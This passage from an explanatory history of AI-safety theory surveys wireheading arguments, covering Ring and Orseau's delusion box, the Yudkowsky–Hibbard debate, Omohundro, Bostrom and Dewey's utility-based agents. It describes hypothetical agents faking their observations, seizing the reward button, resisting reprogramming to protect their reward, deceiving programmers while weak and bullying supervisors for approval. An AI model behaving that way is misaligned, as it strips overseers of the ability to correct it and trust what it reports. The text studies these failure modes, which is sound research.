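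Ring and Orseau represent this with a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. They divide the world into an inner environment, such as the office, and the box, through which everything from the office must pass:

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

*o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* is what the office sends at step *t*, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent receives. Each action *a<sub>t</sub>* consists of an ordinary action, such as rolling forward, and a small program for the box to run. The program determines how the function *d* rewrites the observation. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged, but the robot could load a program that leaves the camera image alone and sets the reward to 1. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to this program, so the supervisor cannot inspect the box.

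They then ask which kinds of agent would use it. All their agents plan as AIXI does, but a general utility function *u*, which gives a number to each history *h*, takes the place of reward. The value of a history is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

where ρ is the agent's probability for the next observation, and *w* sets how much the utility at each future step counts. The four agents in the paper differ only in *u* and *w*.

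| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The near future up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations show the goal achieved, otherwise 0 | All future steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | The near future up to a fixed horizon, equally |
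| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when less probability remains on environments that fit the history | One step at a fixed distance in the future |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with Hutter's program-length weights as its probabilities.

Statement 1 in the paper is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let *P*(DB) be the probability it assigns to there being a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, using the box is worth at least *P*(DB), since the box delivers a constant reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *P*(DB) · r̄ + (1 − *P*(DB)), which generously assumes that honest behaviour would earn the full reward in any world without a box. Using the box is certainly better when the first quantity exceeds the second:

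$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The higher the average, the more confident the agent must be in the box before it gives up honest work, but it doesn't need to be certain as long as the average is below 1.

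The agent switches by the time *P*(DB) reaches the threshold, and may switch earlier, because the calculation's assumptions about both options are unfavorable to the box. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from a failed attempt to use one. It should make the attempt as soon as *P*(DB) exceeds one half. If a failed attempt would yield as much as honest work, any chance that the box exists is enough.

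### Agents that fail without any reward

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, even though it receives no reward. Its goal is defined over observations, so it can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A robot whose goal is to see a full bin can show itself a picture of one. The value of success halves with every step of delay, so the agent can gain a lot by faking the evidence if that is faster. If actually achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, the agent will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or 1/128. With these numbers, the goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence of a box than the reinforcement-learning agent does.

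The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its inputs correctly, and the box can supply a sequence simple enough to predict perfectly. The agent will make fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than identifying the exact environment behind it. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent considers a box more likely than not, it will immediately block the real observations, because it might still fail to predict them.

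Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises when it rules out candidate environments, and inputs it wrote itself cannot rule out any. The formal statement covers an idealized version that already knows the true environment, and the paper predicts that the learning version will behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their argument supports this only with regard to avoiding self-deception. An agent built to learn as much as possible about an office has no reason to clean it or to leave the people in it undisturbed.

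Two agents that receive no reward also use the box, so reward cannot be the whole cause. Ring and Orseau attribute the problem to agents having no inherent interest in the environment, but "only in some inner value". The reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents all score their inputs regardless of where they came from. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its history, but that history includes the programs it loaded into the box, so it can discount observations it fabricated. The weakness therefore lies in objectives that the right inputs can satisfy regardless of their origin. Replacing a reward with a goal does not remove this weakness if the goal is still a pattern of observations.

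Ring and Orseau also compare using the box to taking drugs, but their comparison counts against Hutter's. The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still reason and receive accurate information about the world. They find the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents closer to human drug users, because these agents must replace their observations and so lose that information.

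### An agent with something to lose

The agents described so far could not die, and using the delusion box put nothing at risk. In a companion paper from the same year, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring had studied agents that could rewrite their own code. The environment could read this code but not alter it. These agents were mortal in the sense that they could change themselves so that they no longer optimized their utility functions.

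In the second half of the delusion-box paper, the environment can also modify the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, where a supervisor or an accident could change it, but it runs on an outside computer of unlimited speed. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

Their best-known result, Statement 6, is that under certain conditions the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. One condition is that the only code that can replace the agent's own is that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. Another is that the agent receives everything the office sends, including the true reward, as well as the altered reward from the box, so it can falsify its reward and still observe its surroundings.

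Under these conditions, an intact agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step, and an overwritten agent gets 0 at every step. The reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility was defined. The reward-maximizing agent and the survival agent also look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is optimal for both.

In the office, a robot with 1,000 steps ahead of it would score 1,000 if nobody interfered. If the supervisor reprogrammed it after 300 steps, it would score only 300, so it would gain 700 by preventing that. Trash no longer affects its score. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent takes the drug and is concerned for its survival because its supply of the drug depends on surviving. Hutter had expected a concern for survival to keep AIXI away from the drug.

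The equivalence depends heavily on how the simpleton behaves. If the replacement program left the box set to 1, the reward would continue after the original code was gone, and the optimal agent would be indifferent to being overwritten. The agent protects the flow of high rewards, so it has reason to protect its own code only if any successor would cut off that flow. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that they argue from a special case, but they suggest that optimal real-world reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box can "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. This is plausible for a robot whose supervisor wants to restore the true reward, since a repair would end the false one.

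The other agents are harder to predict once they can die. A goal-seeking agent may need accurate information to stay safe, which conflicts with faking its observations. It might look for a safe state before using the delusion box, and Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment. If pursuing the real goal is dangerous, it may prefer the box. A prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it must observe the world to live longer, but each wrong prediction lowers its utility.

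The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, since it must be able to choose its actions intelligently, and the threat of death makes it more timid. But staying intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything new, so Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the agent does not reduce to a survival agent.

### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments". They say they avoided the words "theorems" and "proofs" because the reasoning is less rigorous, though they gave proofs where they could. The inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent is still simple enough to check by hand. An agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected reward will use the box if it assigns a high enough probability to the box's existence and expects more reward from using it than from acting without it. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael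 Osborne later argued for a related conclusion from explicitly listed assumptions.

The argument's largest assumption is that an agent calculates how each course of action would score on an explicit objective and takes the one that scores best. All four agents do this. An approximation such as MC-AIXI-CTW also plans this way, so the argument would apply to it if it could learn to predict the effects of a delusion box. An agent that has only acquired habits from past rewards doesn't make this calculation, so the inequality can't be used to predict what it will do.

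The agent must also come to believe that the delusion box exists. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau say that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but they assume it has already explored enough to make its estimate of *P*(DB) "as high as needed". They also expect each learning agent to converge on the behaviour of an agent that knows the true environment, and they mention AIXI as a precedent.

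Work on AIXI itself gives reason to doubt this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reports that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. It also cites Orseau's 2010 and 2013 results that AIXI does not eventually behave optimally in every computable environment.

The delusion-box paper gives an example of how an agent can stop exploring. In one environment, the survival agent loses its code for a single step whenever it chooses action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless. Ring and Orseau borrowed the technique from Orseau's earlier proof about AIXI. A reward-seeking agent could likewise fail to discover a delusion box if its early attempts to tamper with its sensors went badly.

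Sometimes even unlimited curiosity would not help. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, or to hell, with a reward of 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. No agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which one it is in, because the first action cannot be undone. Similarly, a robot cannot learn by trial and error how to rewire its reward receiver if a clumsy attempt would destroy the robot.

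These difficulties weaken the prediction that a learning agent will find the box, but they do not show that the agent will never learn about it. An agent that plans can learn about a device without touching it, by reading a manual or watching an engineer. Ring and Orseau's inequality applies however the agent formed its belief about the box, but they have not shown that every learning agent in a world with a box will form a strong enough belief.

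Later writers on safety used AIXI and the delusion box as models of advanced AI in general. The 2014 article *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* concentrates on agents inspired by AIXI. A passage quoted in the forum post *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* says Ring and Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own inputs to maximize reward, and compares them to the lever-pressing rats of the 1950s. But only one of the three kinds of agent that use the box maximizes reward. Ring and Orseau's agents also differ from rats that first stepped on the pedal by accident, because they choose the box for what they expect it to do.

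## Early rejections of reinforcement learning for superintelligence, 2001 to 2014

A decade before Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence were arguing about whether reward could give such a machine good values. Critics made two objections, often together. The *wrong-concept objection* is that a machine may learn something other than what its rewards were meant to teach, as the office robot would if it came to treat the supervisor's handwritten notes as trash. The *signal objection*, the only one of the two that assumes reward is the machine's motive, is that the machine may come to care about the reward itself and try to take control of the reward button.

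### Feedback without pleasure

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to design a machine that would keep benefiting people however intelligent it became. He often met the objection that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain, because nothing else would be rational.

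Yudkowsky thought that learning through pain was a feature of animals, not of minds in general. In its basic form, pain is negative feedback that makes whatever thought or habit led to harm less likely to recur. Evolution had to make this feedback automatic because early animals could not reason about their own mistakes. An AI that slipped on a banana peel while trying to cross a room could work out which of its habits had distracted it and weaken them, because doing so would help it cross rooms.

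Some feedback follows from probability theory alone. In one of the book's examples, an AI wants a loud noise, which is worth 100 to it. After watching a thunderstorm through a camera, it is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise, and it expects a flash to work 95% of the time if they do. It can flash its monitor at a cost of 1. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, so it tries, and nothing happens. Its confidence falls to

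$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Another flash is still worth trying. When that fails too, the AI's confidence that a flash will lead to noise drops to about 1%, the expected benefit is too small to justify another try, and the AI stops. The failures change its beliefs about flashes but not how much it wants noise. In a footnote, Yudkowsky leaves open whether the AI wants the noise or just a high reading from its microphone. The later delusion box argument depends on that difference.

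A subtler version of the objection holds that whichever piece of code registers success must become the system's real goal. Yudkowsky called this the wirehead fallacy. He asked why a mind that had replaced its goals with a counter of goals achieved would not then replace the counter with a belief that the counter was high. This reply is not strong, since a designer could end the regress by writing the counter into the decision rule. His better reply is that an agent compares plans by how far each possible future would fulfil its current goals, not by how pleased its future self would be. The prospect of a breakdown that would flood it with pleasure would therefore alarm it ("Uh oh") rather than attract it ("Oh boy!").

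Yudkowsky still regarded wireheading as a possible malfunction. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule came close to the maximum rating of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code where the rules could not modify it. Yudkowsky expected such a barrier to work only in the early stages, after which the AI would have to recognize for itself that tampering would defeat its goals. Eurisko's rule had no goals. Its rating rose because the scoring procedure favoured it, so the episode is evidence about what a selection process can produce rather than what an intelligent agent wants.

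*Creating Friendly AI* therefore rejected the inference that a system guided by feedback necessarily pursues that feedback. But its reassurance applies only to a machine that already plans according to goals about the world, and a designer who has only rewards to work with still has to produce such a machine. In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky himself could not think of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms.

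### Reinforcing a machine with human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in his 2001 article *Super-intelligent machines* using rewards to give machines what he called "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour positively and unhappiness reinforced it negatively. The machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's proposal in an email of 6 June 2006.

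In reinforcement learning terms, the hard-wired recognizer is the reward function. Hibbard regarded choosing it well as the central problem of safety, and in a December 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky he wrote that the key was "controlling the values that reinforce learning". They also disagreed about politics. Hibbard's first criticism in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) was that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognize the importance of the political process in creating safe AI.

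The technical dispute began in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. Alongside it, he told a story about the US Army, which had supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. (Yudkowsky later acknowledged that he had never found the story's original source.) He then asked whether Hibbard's recognizer would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human, and whether a superintelligence using it would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

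Hibbard's first reply, on 5 June, complained that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he argued, engineers could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures would not fool. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) made the point more sharply, calling it contradictory for Yudkowsky to assume a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or to a failure of friendliness.

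Yudkowsky answered that he meant a failure of friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, as could an ordinary neural network, because the two images contain different pixels. But being able to tell them apart does not determine which of them belongs in the category "smile". He imagined a machine trained on three smiles as positive examples and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The machine later encounters new smiles, galaxies and molecular smileys. A rule that classifies the smileys as smiles fits the training examples exactly as well as one that excludes them. Nothing in the examples favours the rule Hibbard wanted, and more computing power would not change that.

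*Magical Categories*, an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2008, puts numbers to this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. Each way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, which makes

$$2^{\left(2^{65536}\right)}$$

concepts. Any realistic number of examples leaves an enormous number of them standing. Which one the machine settles on depends on how it generalizes, and its designers may not know how it does.

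Hibbard replied on 15 June that people constantly depend on agreeing about categories. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its classifications. He had a good case that the machine would be able to learn this, since a machine that could take over the galaxy could surely predict that people would not call a molecular smiley a person. But the 2001 design trains the recognizer first, then fixes it and keeps it separate from whatever the machine learns afterwards. The machine could predict exactly what people would call a smile while its values still came from a recognizer that classified smiles differently. The two assumptions Hibbard called contradictory are about different parts of the machine, so both can be true.

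### Where the objections run together

The smiley-face argument is usually a wrong-concept objection, and its clearest statement is in the email of 12 June. For the argument to work, training must give the machine a concept that fits the examples but differs from the intended one elsewhere, and the machine must pursue whatever falls under that concept on an enormous scale. The machine does not have to want reward, since one that sincerely cared about smiles and knew nothing about its recognizer could still fill the galaxy with the wrong kind of smiles.

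In his email of 6 June, though, Yudkowsky had moved towards the signal objection. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody ever corrects it during training for counting them as smiles. Once it is superintelligent, correction no longer works, because the smileys it can make would far outweigh its programmers' "frantic frowns". This could describe a machine whose goal is smiles in the world and which miscounts them, or equally one that adds up its positive and negative reinforcement and has found an easy source of the positive kind.

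Tiling the galaxy with smiley faces makes sense only for a machine whose goal is the smileys themselves. A machine whose goal is reinforcement could instead show its recognizer a single picture forever, or bypass the recognizer and set its output to the maximum. It might still seize resources to protect that arrangement.

Hibbard did not draw this distinction either. His *Reply to AIRisk* describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. This treats the statement of the task as a description of what the agent wants. In his email of 15 June, he insisted that reinforcement learning was the statement of a problem that many algorithms could solve. He gave the example of natural selection, in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations. But a mutation has no motives, so if the framework is that broad, we cannot infer a system's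 motives from the fact that it is a reinforcement learner.

### Hibbard changes the design

Hibbard had already revised his proposal by the time of the debate. In the 2004 version, which he quoted to Yudkowsky on 5 June, one group of learning processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness, using agreement from the people it currently recognizes as reinforcement. Another group learns how to act, using the happiness the first group detects as reinforcement. The first group would keep learning as the world changed.

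On 7 June Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired recognition in the 2001 paper, though he was not sure it would inevitably fail. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, in which the superintelligence would recognize humans and their emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across the population, so changing the number of people would bring no automatic gain, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people's interactions affect this. A week later he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

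Yudkowsky compared these conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. If agreement reinforced the recognizer, he argued, the machine might fill the world with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys. This applies the wrong-concept objection to "agreement" instead of "smile", and is somewhat unfair to a design that lets people keep correcting the machine. But the revision also made Hibbard's design more vulnerable to the signal objection, because people's agreement now shaped the reward function. A machine seeking reward could get more of it by manipulating people or by changing whom it recognized as human. With a fixed recognizer, neither would have changed the standard it used.

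*Magical Categories* added a case in which the machine learns the concept of a human smile perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires a human face into a permanent smile and makes copies. The mistake is using smiles as a stand-in for happiness, and again the machine need not care about reward. A reader commented on the essay that such a machine would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak. The smiles it could earn by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with those it could manufacture later, so its main motive for good behaviour would be to trick them. On this reasoning, deception follows from wanting something on a large scale, whether reward or smiles.

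### AIXI and the reward channel

AIXI, Hutter's proposal, was a purer example for the signal objection. Yudkowsky told Hibbard on 6 June 2006 that he would have liked to use it in the chapter, because it was the only proposal rigorous enough that its author could not answer every criticism by promising a better algorithm. He left it out because it would have taken too much space to explain.

By the mid-2000s, Yudkowsky was arguing that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel. As long as people held the reward button and AIXI could not take it from them, pleasing them would be the best way to get reward, so AIXI would appear well behaved. Once it could take the button, their approval would no longer matter to it, and their ability to interfere would be a threat. Dai had raised the central difficulty in 2002, when he warned that an agent smarter than its evaluator would exploit the evaluator.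 Yudkowsky later traced the problem to a limit of AIXI's formula, which designers could use to optimize any function of AIXI's sense data, including reward, but not a quality of the outside world.

This argument is strong for AIXI, subject to the doubts about whether AIXI would learn that it could seize the reward channel. It depends entirely on the agent being motivated by reward, which is true of AIXI because Hutter defined it that way. It applies to Hibbard's machine only if that machine also chooses its actions by predicting reward. Yudkowsky did not think that training generally gives a system the objective it was trained on, and he explicitly denied this in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022).

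### Why a self-improving machine might refuse the wire

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that machines able to improve themselves would tend to protect their utility functions, because a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would destroy its collection, so it would go to great lengths to prevent the alteration.

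Omohundro applied the same reasoning to wireheading, which he treated as a kind of counterfeit utility and compared to counterfeiting money. In his account, pleasure signals that something valuable has happened, and drugs or electrodes produce the signal without the value. He too cited the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. He argued that a self-improving machine would recognize this weakness in itself and guard against it.

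Whether this holds depends on what the utility function measures. Suppose the office robot can either put 500 pieces of trash in the bin, for a recorded reward of 500, or rewire its receiver to record a million and leave the trash on the floor. If its utility is the amount of trash in the bin, rewiring is worth 0, so it picks up the trash. It will rewire the receiver if its utility is the recorded reward, because that option is then worth a million. Rewiring serves this second robot's goal, and it would resist a supervisor who tried to change that goal to clean floors. Omohundro's argument for protecting goals therefore applies to both robots, but his argument against wireheading assumes that the machine's utility measures something other than the reward signal. That assumption was false for the reinforcement-learning agent that Ring and Orseau described three years later.

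His argument therefore holds only if the agent is not motivated by reward. Like *Creating Friendly AI*, it starts with an agent that has a utility function and uses that function to evaluate changes, so it can't be used to predict which utility function, if any, a training run will produce.

### Bostrom's verdict

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these arguments to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term *perverse instantiation* for an outcome that satisfies a goal's criteria but violates the intentions of the people who set it. For example, a superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

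Bostrom treated wireheading as another case of perverse instantiation, in which an AI whose final goal is to maximize its discounted future reward takes over the reward signal and clamps it at its maximum. He warned against picturing such an AI as a harmless addict, because it could still use more resources to make the signal last longer or to protect it from disruption. This case requires an agent that pursues reward, whereas the electrodes and the frozen smiles require only an agent that pursues a badly chosen goal.

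Later in the book, Bostrom considered how designers might give an AI its values, and he found reinforcement learning unpromising. A reinforcement learner may seem to acquire values, because many such systems learn to estimate how good each situation is. He argued that these estimates measure only how useful a situation is for getting reward. To the extent that the agent has a final goal, that goal is always to maximize future reward. Such an agent is therefore likely to wirehead if its model of the world becomes good enough for it to discover that option.

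Bostrom's argument is the most influential version of the inference from an agent's training task to its motive. A value function estimates future reward because its designers defined it that way, and an agent that used one to choose actions would go to the reward button once the function accurately estimated the reward for pressing it. But REINFORCE in its simplest form learns no value function, and some methods use one only during training and then discard it. The remaining policy may have learned to clean, to press buttons or to seek reward, and which of these it learned can't be determined from the algorithm's definition. Bostrom's qualification, "in so far as" the agent has a final goal, allows for a system with no final goal, but not for one that training has given a final goal other than reward.

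He allowed that reinforcement learning might have a place inside a safe AI if a motivation system built on some other principle controlled it. Designers would then have to give that system the right values by other means. Daniel Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012 had already proposed replacing reward with utility functions for this purpose.

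## Utility-based agents proposed as a cure, 2011 to 2016

Between 2011 and 2016, several researchers tried to prevent wireheading by giving agents a utility function in place of a reward signal. Daniel Dewey, who was working with the Singularity Institute, proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which appeared in the same conference proceedings as Ring and Orseau's description of the delusion box. Dewey assumed that reinforcement learners "by definition" act to maximize the reward they observe. He concluded that reinforcement learning can produce only "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards", and that advanced AI built this way would often work at cross-purposes to people. His assumption is true of AIXI, which was his model of a reinforcement learner, but it doesn't apply to a network trained with REINFORCE.

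### Three ways to score a history

Dewey compared three agents that all plan as AIXI does. They differ only in the score they give to each complete history *h* of actions and observations that might have accumulated by the final step *m*. With *k* for the current step, the scores are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Reward maximizer:}\quad & r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \\
\text{Observation-utility maximizer:}\quad & U(h) \\
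\text{Value learner:}\quad & \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)
\end{aligned}$$

The reward maximizer adds up the rewards it receives from outside. The observation-utility maximizer applies a fixed function *U*, written by its designers, to the whole history. The value learner considers many candidate utility functions and weights each by its probability given the history.

The second formula expresses Omohundro's argument for protecting goals as a decision rule. If the office robot's *U* counts the trash it has put in the bin, the robot will not replace *U* with a function that counts button presses, because it scores the resulting future with its current *U*. The designers don't need a separate rule against changing *U*.

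Protecting *U* does not help if the robot can get a high score by tampering with the evidence. Suppose two histories end with the same camera image of a full bin. In one, the robot collected twenty pieces of trash, and in the other, it taped a photograph over the lens. If *U* depends only on the images, both histories score the same and the photograph is quicker, which is why Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box. But a history also records what the robot did, so *U* can give 20 to the first and 0 to the second. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, call this the main advantage of utility functions over reward. The designers have to anticipate every way the robot could tamper with the evidence and write a *U* that recognizes each one.

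Dewey's value learner was meant to require less of the designers. Suppose the robot finds a stack of papers beside the bin. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a utility function on which throwing the stack away is worth 1, and 0.4 to one on which it is worth −5. Leaving the stack is worth 0 on both. Throwing it away therefore has an expected value of 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. If asking the supervisor reduces utility by 0.1 and reveals which function is correct, asking first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot asks. The formula includes the benefit of asking because it weights the utility functions by the evidence in the completed history, which will include the answer. An agent that scored every future with its present mixture of the two functions would find no benefit in asking.

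The designers must still supply *P*(*U* | *h*), the rule for what counts as evidence. The rule might treat the supervisor's "yes" as conclusive however the robot obtained it. If bullying the supervisor into saying yes also reduces utility by 0.1, bullying is then worth 0.9 and the robot prefers it to asking. A rule that gave no weight to extorted answers would remove the gain from bullying. The sum in the third formula is a function of the history, so a value learner is mathematically an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated *U*. Dewey had changed how designers specify the objective, but the agent's safety still depends on what they specify.

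### The charge that nothing had changed

A draft of Dewey's paper drew objections before the conference. In *Learning What to Value*, a newsgroup thread named after the draft, Tyler (2011) called the paper one of the most important he had recently come across. Curt Welch replied that any observation-utility maximizer or value learner that somebody actually built would be a reward maximizer. He argued that such a machine must contain hardware that calculates expected value, so we can regard it as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximize the first one's output. Because this hardware is physical, a sufficiently intelligent agent will, in his view, realize that it can alter the hardware. Welch thought it made no difference whether we call the hardware part of the agent or part of its environment.

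Tyler agreed in part. He expected machines like Dewey's to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he did not think all such systems would. He also thought it made some difference whether the evaluation hardware is inside or outside the agent. Designers who build it into the agent can wire in the goal directly, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to work out the goal from its rewards.

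Dewey answered that an observation-utility maximizer tries to bring about a world that scores highly on its current utility function, not one to which it will later assign a high utility. Welch's phrase "maximize the output of that calculation" could describe either goal. When the trash-counting robot considers rewiring its calculator to print a million, it evaluates that plan with the calculator still intact. The predicted future has no trash in the bin, so the calculator returns 0. The million would appear only after the rewiring, and the current *U* does not count the calculator's readings. Welch had shown that the agent could tamper with its calculator, but not that it would have a motive to do so.

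Everitt and colleagues later turned Dewey's answer into a theorem. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. In one of their examples, a chess program submits its moves through a text interface, and a bug lets it also submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose the program gets a reward of 1 for each win and expects to win nine of its next ten games. By its current function, the command is worth roughly nothing, because the modified program will have no reason to win. By the new function, every step after the command is worth the maximum. An agent that scores the future with whatever function it will have by then submits the command. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification might also submit it, since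 it would regard the command as harmless text.

The theorem supports Dewey's answer but also limits what that answer achieves. The chess program's original utility function was its latest reward, so an agent that keeps that function will refuse the command but still have a strong incentive to falsify the reward.

The theorem also assumes an agent that looks ahead, and Welch doubted that practical machines would. He thought that predicting many steps ahead was hopeless in a world full of other machines, and that a practical AI would choose whatever had worked best in similar circumstances, without simulating the consequences. Dewey's answer does not protect such a machine, because the machine never applies *U* to a predicted future. If it accidentally made its own calculator give a high reading, that reading could reinforce whatever it had just done, much as the scoring procedure favoured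 Eurisko's self-crediting rule. But Welch's original argument doesn't apply to this machine either, since it depends on the agent working out that it can tamper and doing so for the sake of the result.

Hibbard objected to the draft on mathematical grounds, arguing that a reward can be defined as 0 until the final step and equal to the utility at that step, so that a reward maximizer would behave exactly like Dewey's agent. Dewey replied that in the reward framework, the agent observes the reward as part of its input from the environment, and defining a reward in an equation doesn't make the environment supply it. If somebody built a device to calculate the utility and send it to the agent, the agent would have a reason to tamper with the device.

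Dewey noted that we can also write any agent as an observation-utility maximizer, and Everitt and colleagues do so with much the same construction that made the robot driving in circles a perfect reward maximizer. If "reward maximizer" means only that some reward function fits the behaviour, Welch was right, but his conclusion about wireheading doesn't follow. That conclusion requires the phrase to mean that the agent chooses actions for the sake of a future reward reading, which Dewey's agents don't do.

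### Utility computed on a model

By September 2011 Hibbard had submitted his own proposal, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2012), which computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the states of the model. Hibbard took the idea from his own habits of thought. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he had a reason to keep accurate.

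In one of his two worked examples, a robot uses a camera to watch a lamp in the next room. Every fourth step, a coin toss determines whether the lamp is on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. At each step, the robot guesses the lamp's state at the next step. The robot also has a box that can replace the camera's one observation, "on" or "off", with whatever the robot chooses.

The utility function gives 1 when the robot's guess matches the lamp. With the box off, the robot is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it cannot see the lamp and averages 0.5. The robot therefore leaves the box off. If utility is instead 1 when the guess matches the *camera reading*, or equivalently if a device gives a reward of 1 for each such match, the robot will use the box, because it can then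 make the camera agree with every guess and average 1.

| What earns 1 | Average with the box off | Average with the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The guess matches the camera reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The guess matches the lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard argues more generally that such an agent does better the more precisely it estimates the state of the world, so it has a reason to keep observing. His other example extends this to something the agent never observes directly. Three switches run through a cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them goes wrong. The agent sees two of the switches and earns utility by matching the third, which it must infer. Because an error can occur at any step, every observation it replaces with a fake makes the inference worse.

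This motive is only as strong as the agent's need for information. In the lamp example, the robot needs to look only once after each coin toss, and on the other three steps it neither gains nor loses by running the box. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a fully predictable environment would stop valuing observations once it had learned an accurate model.

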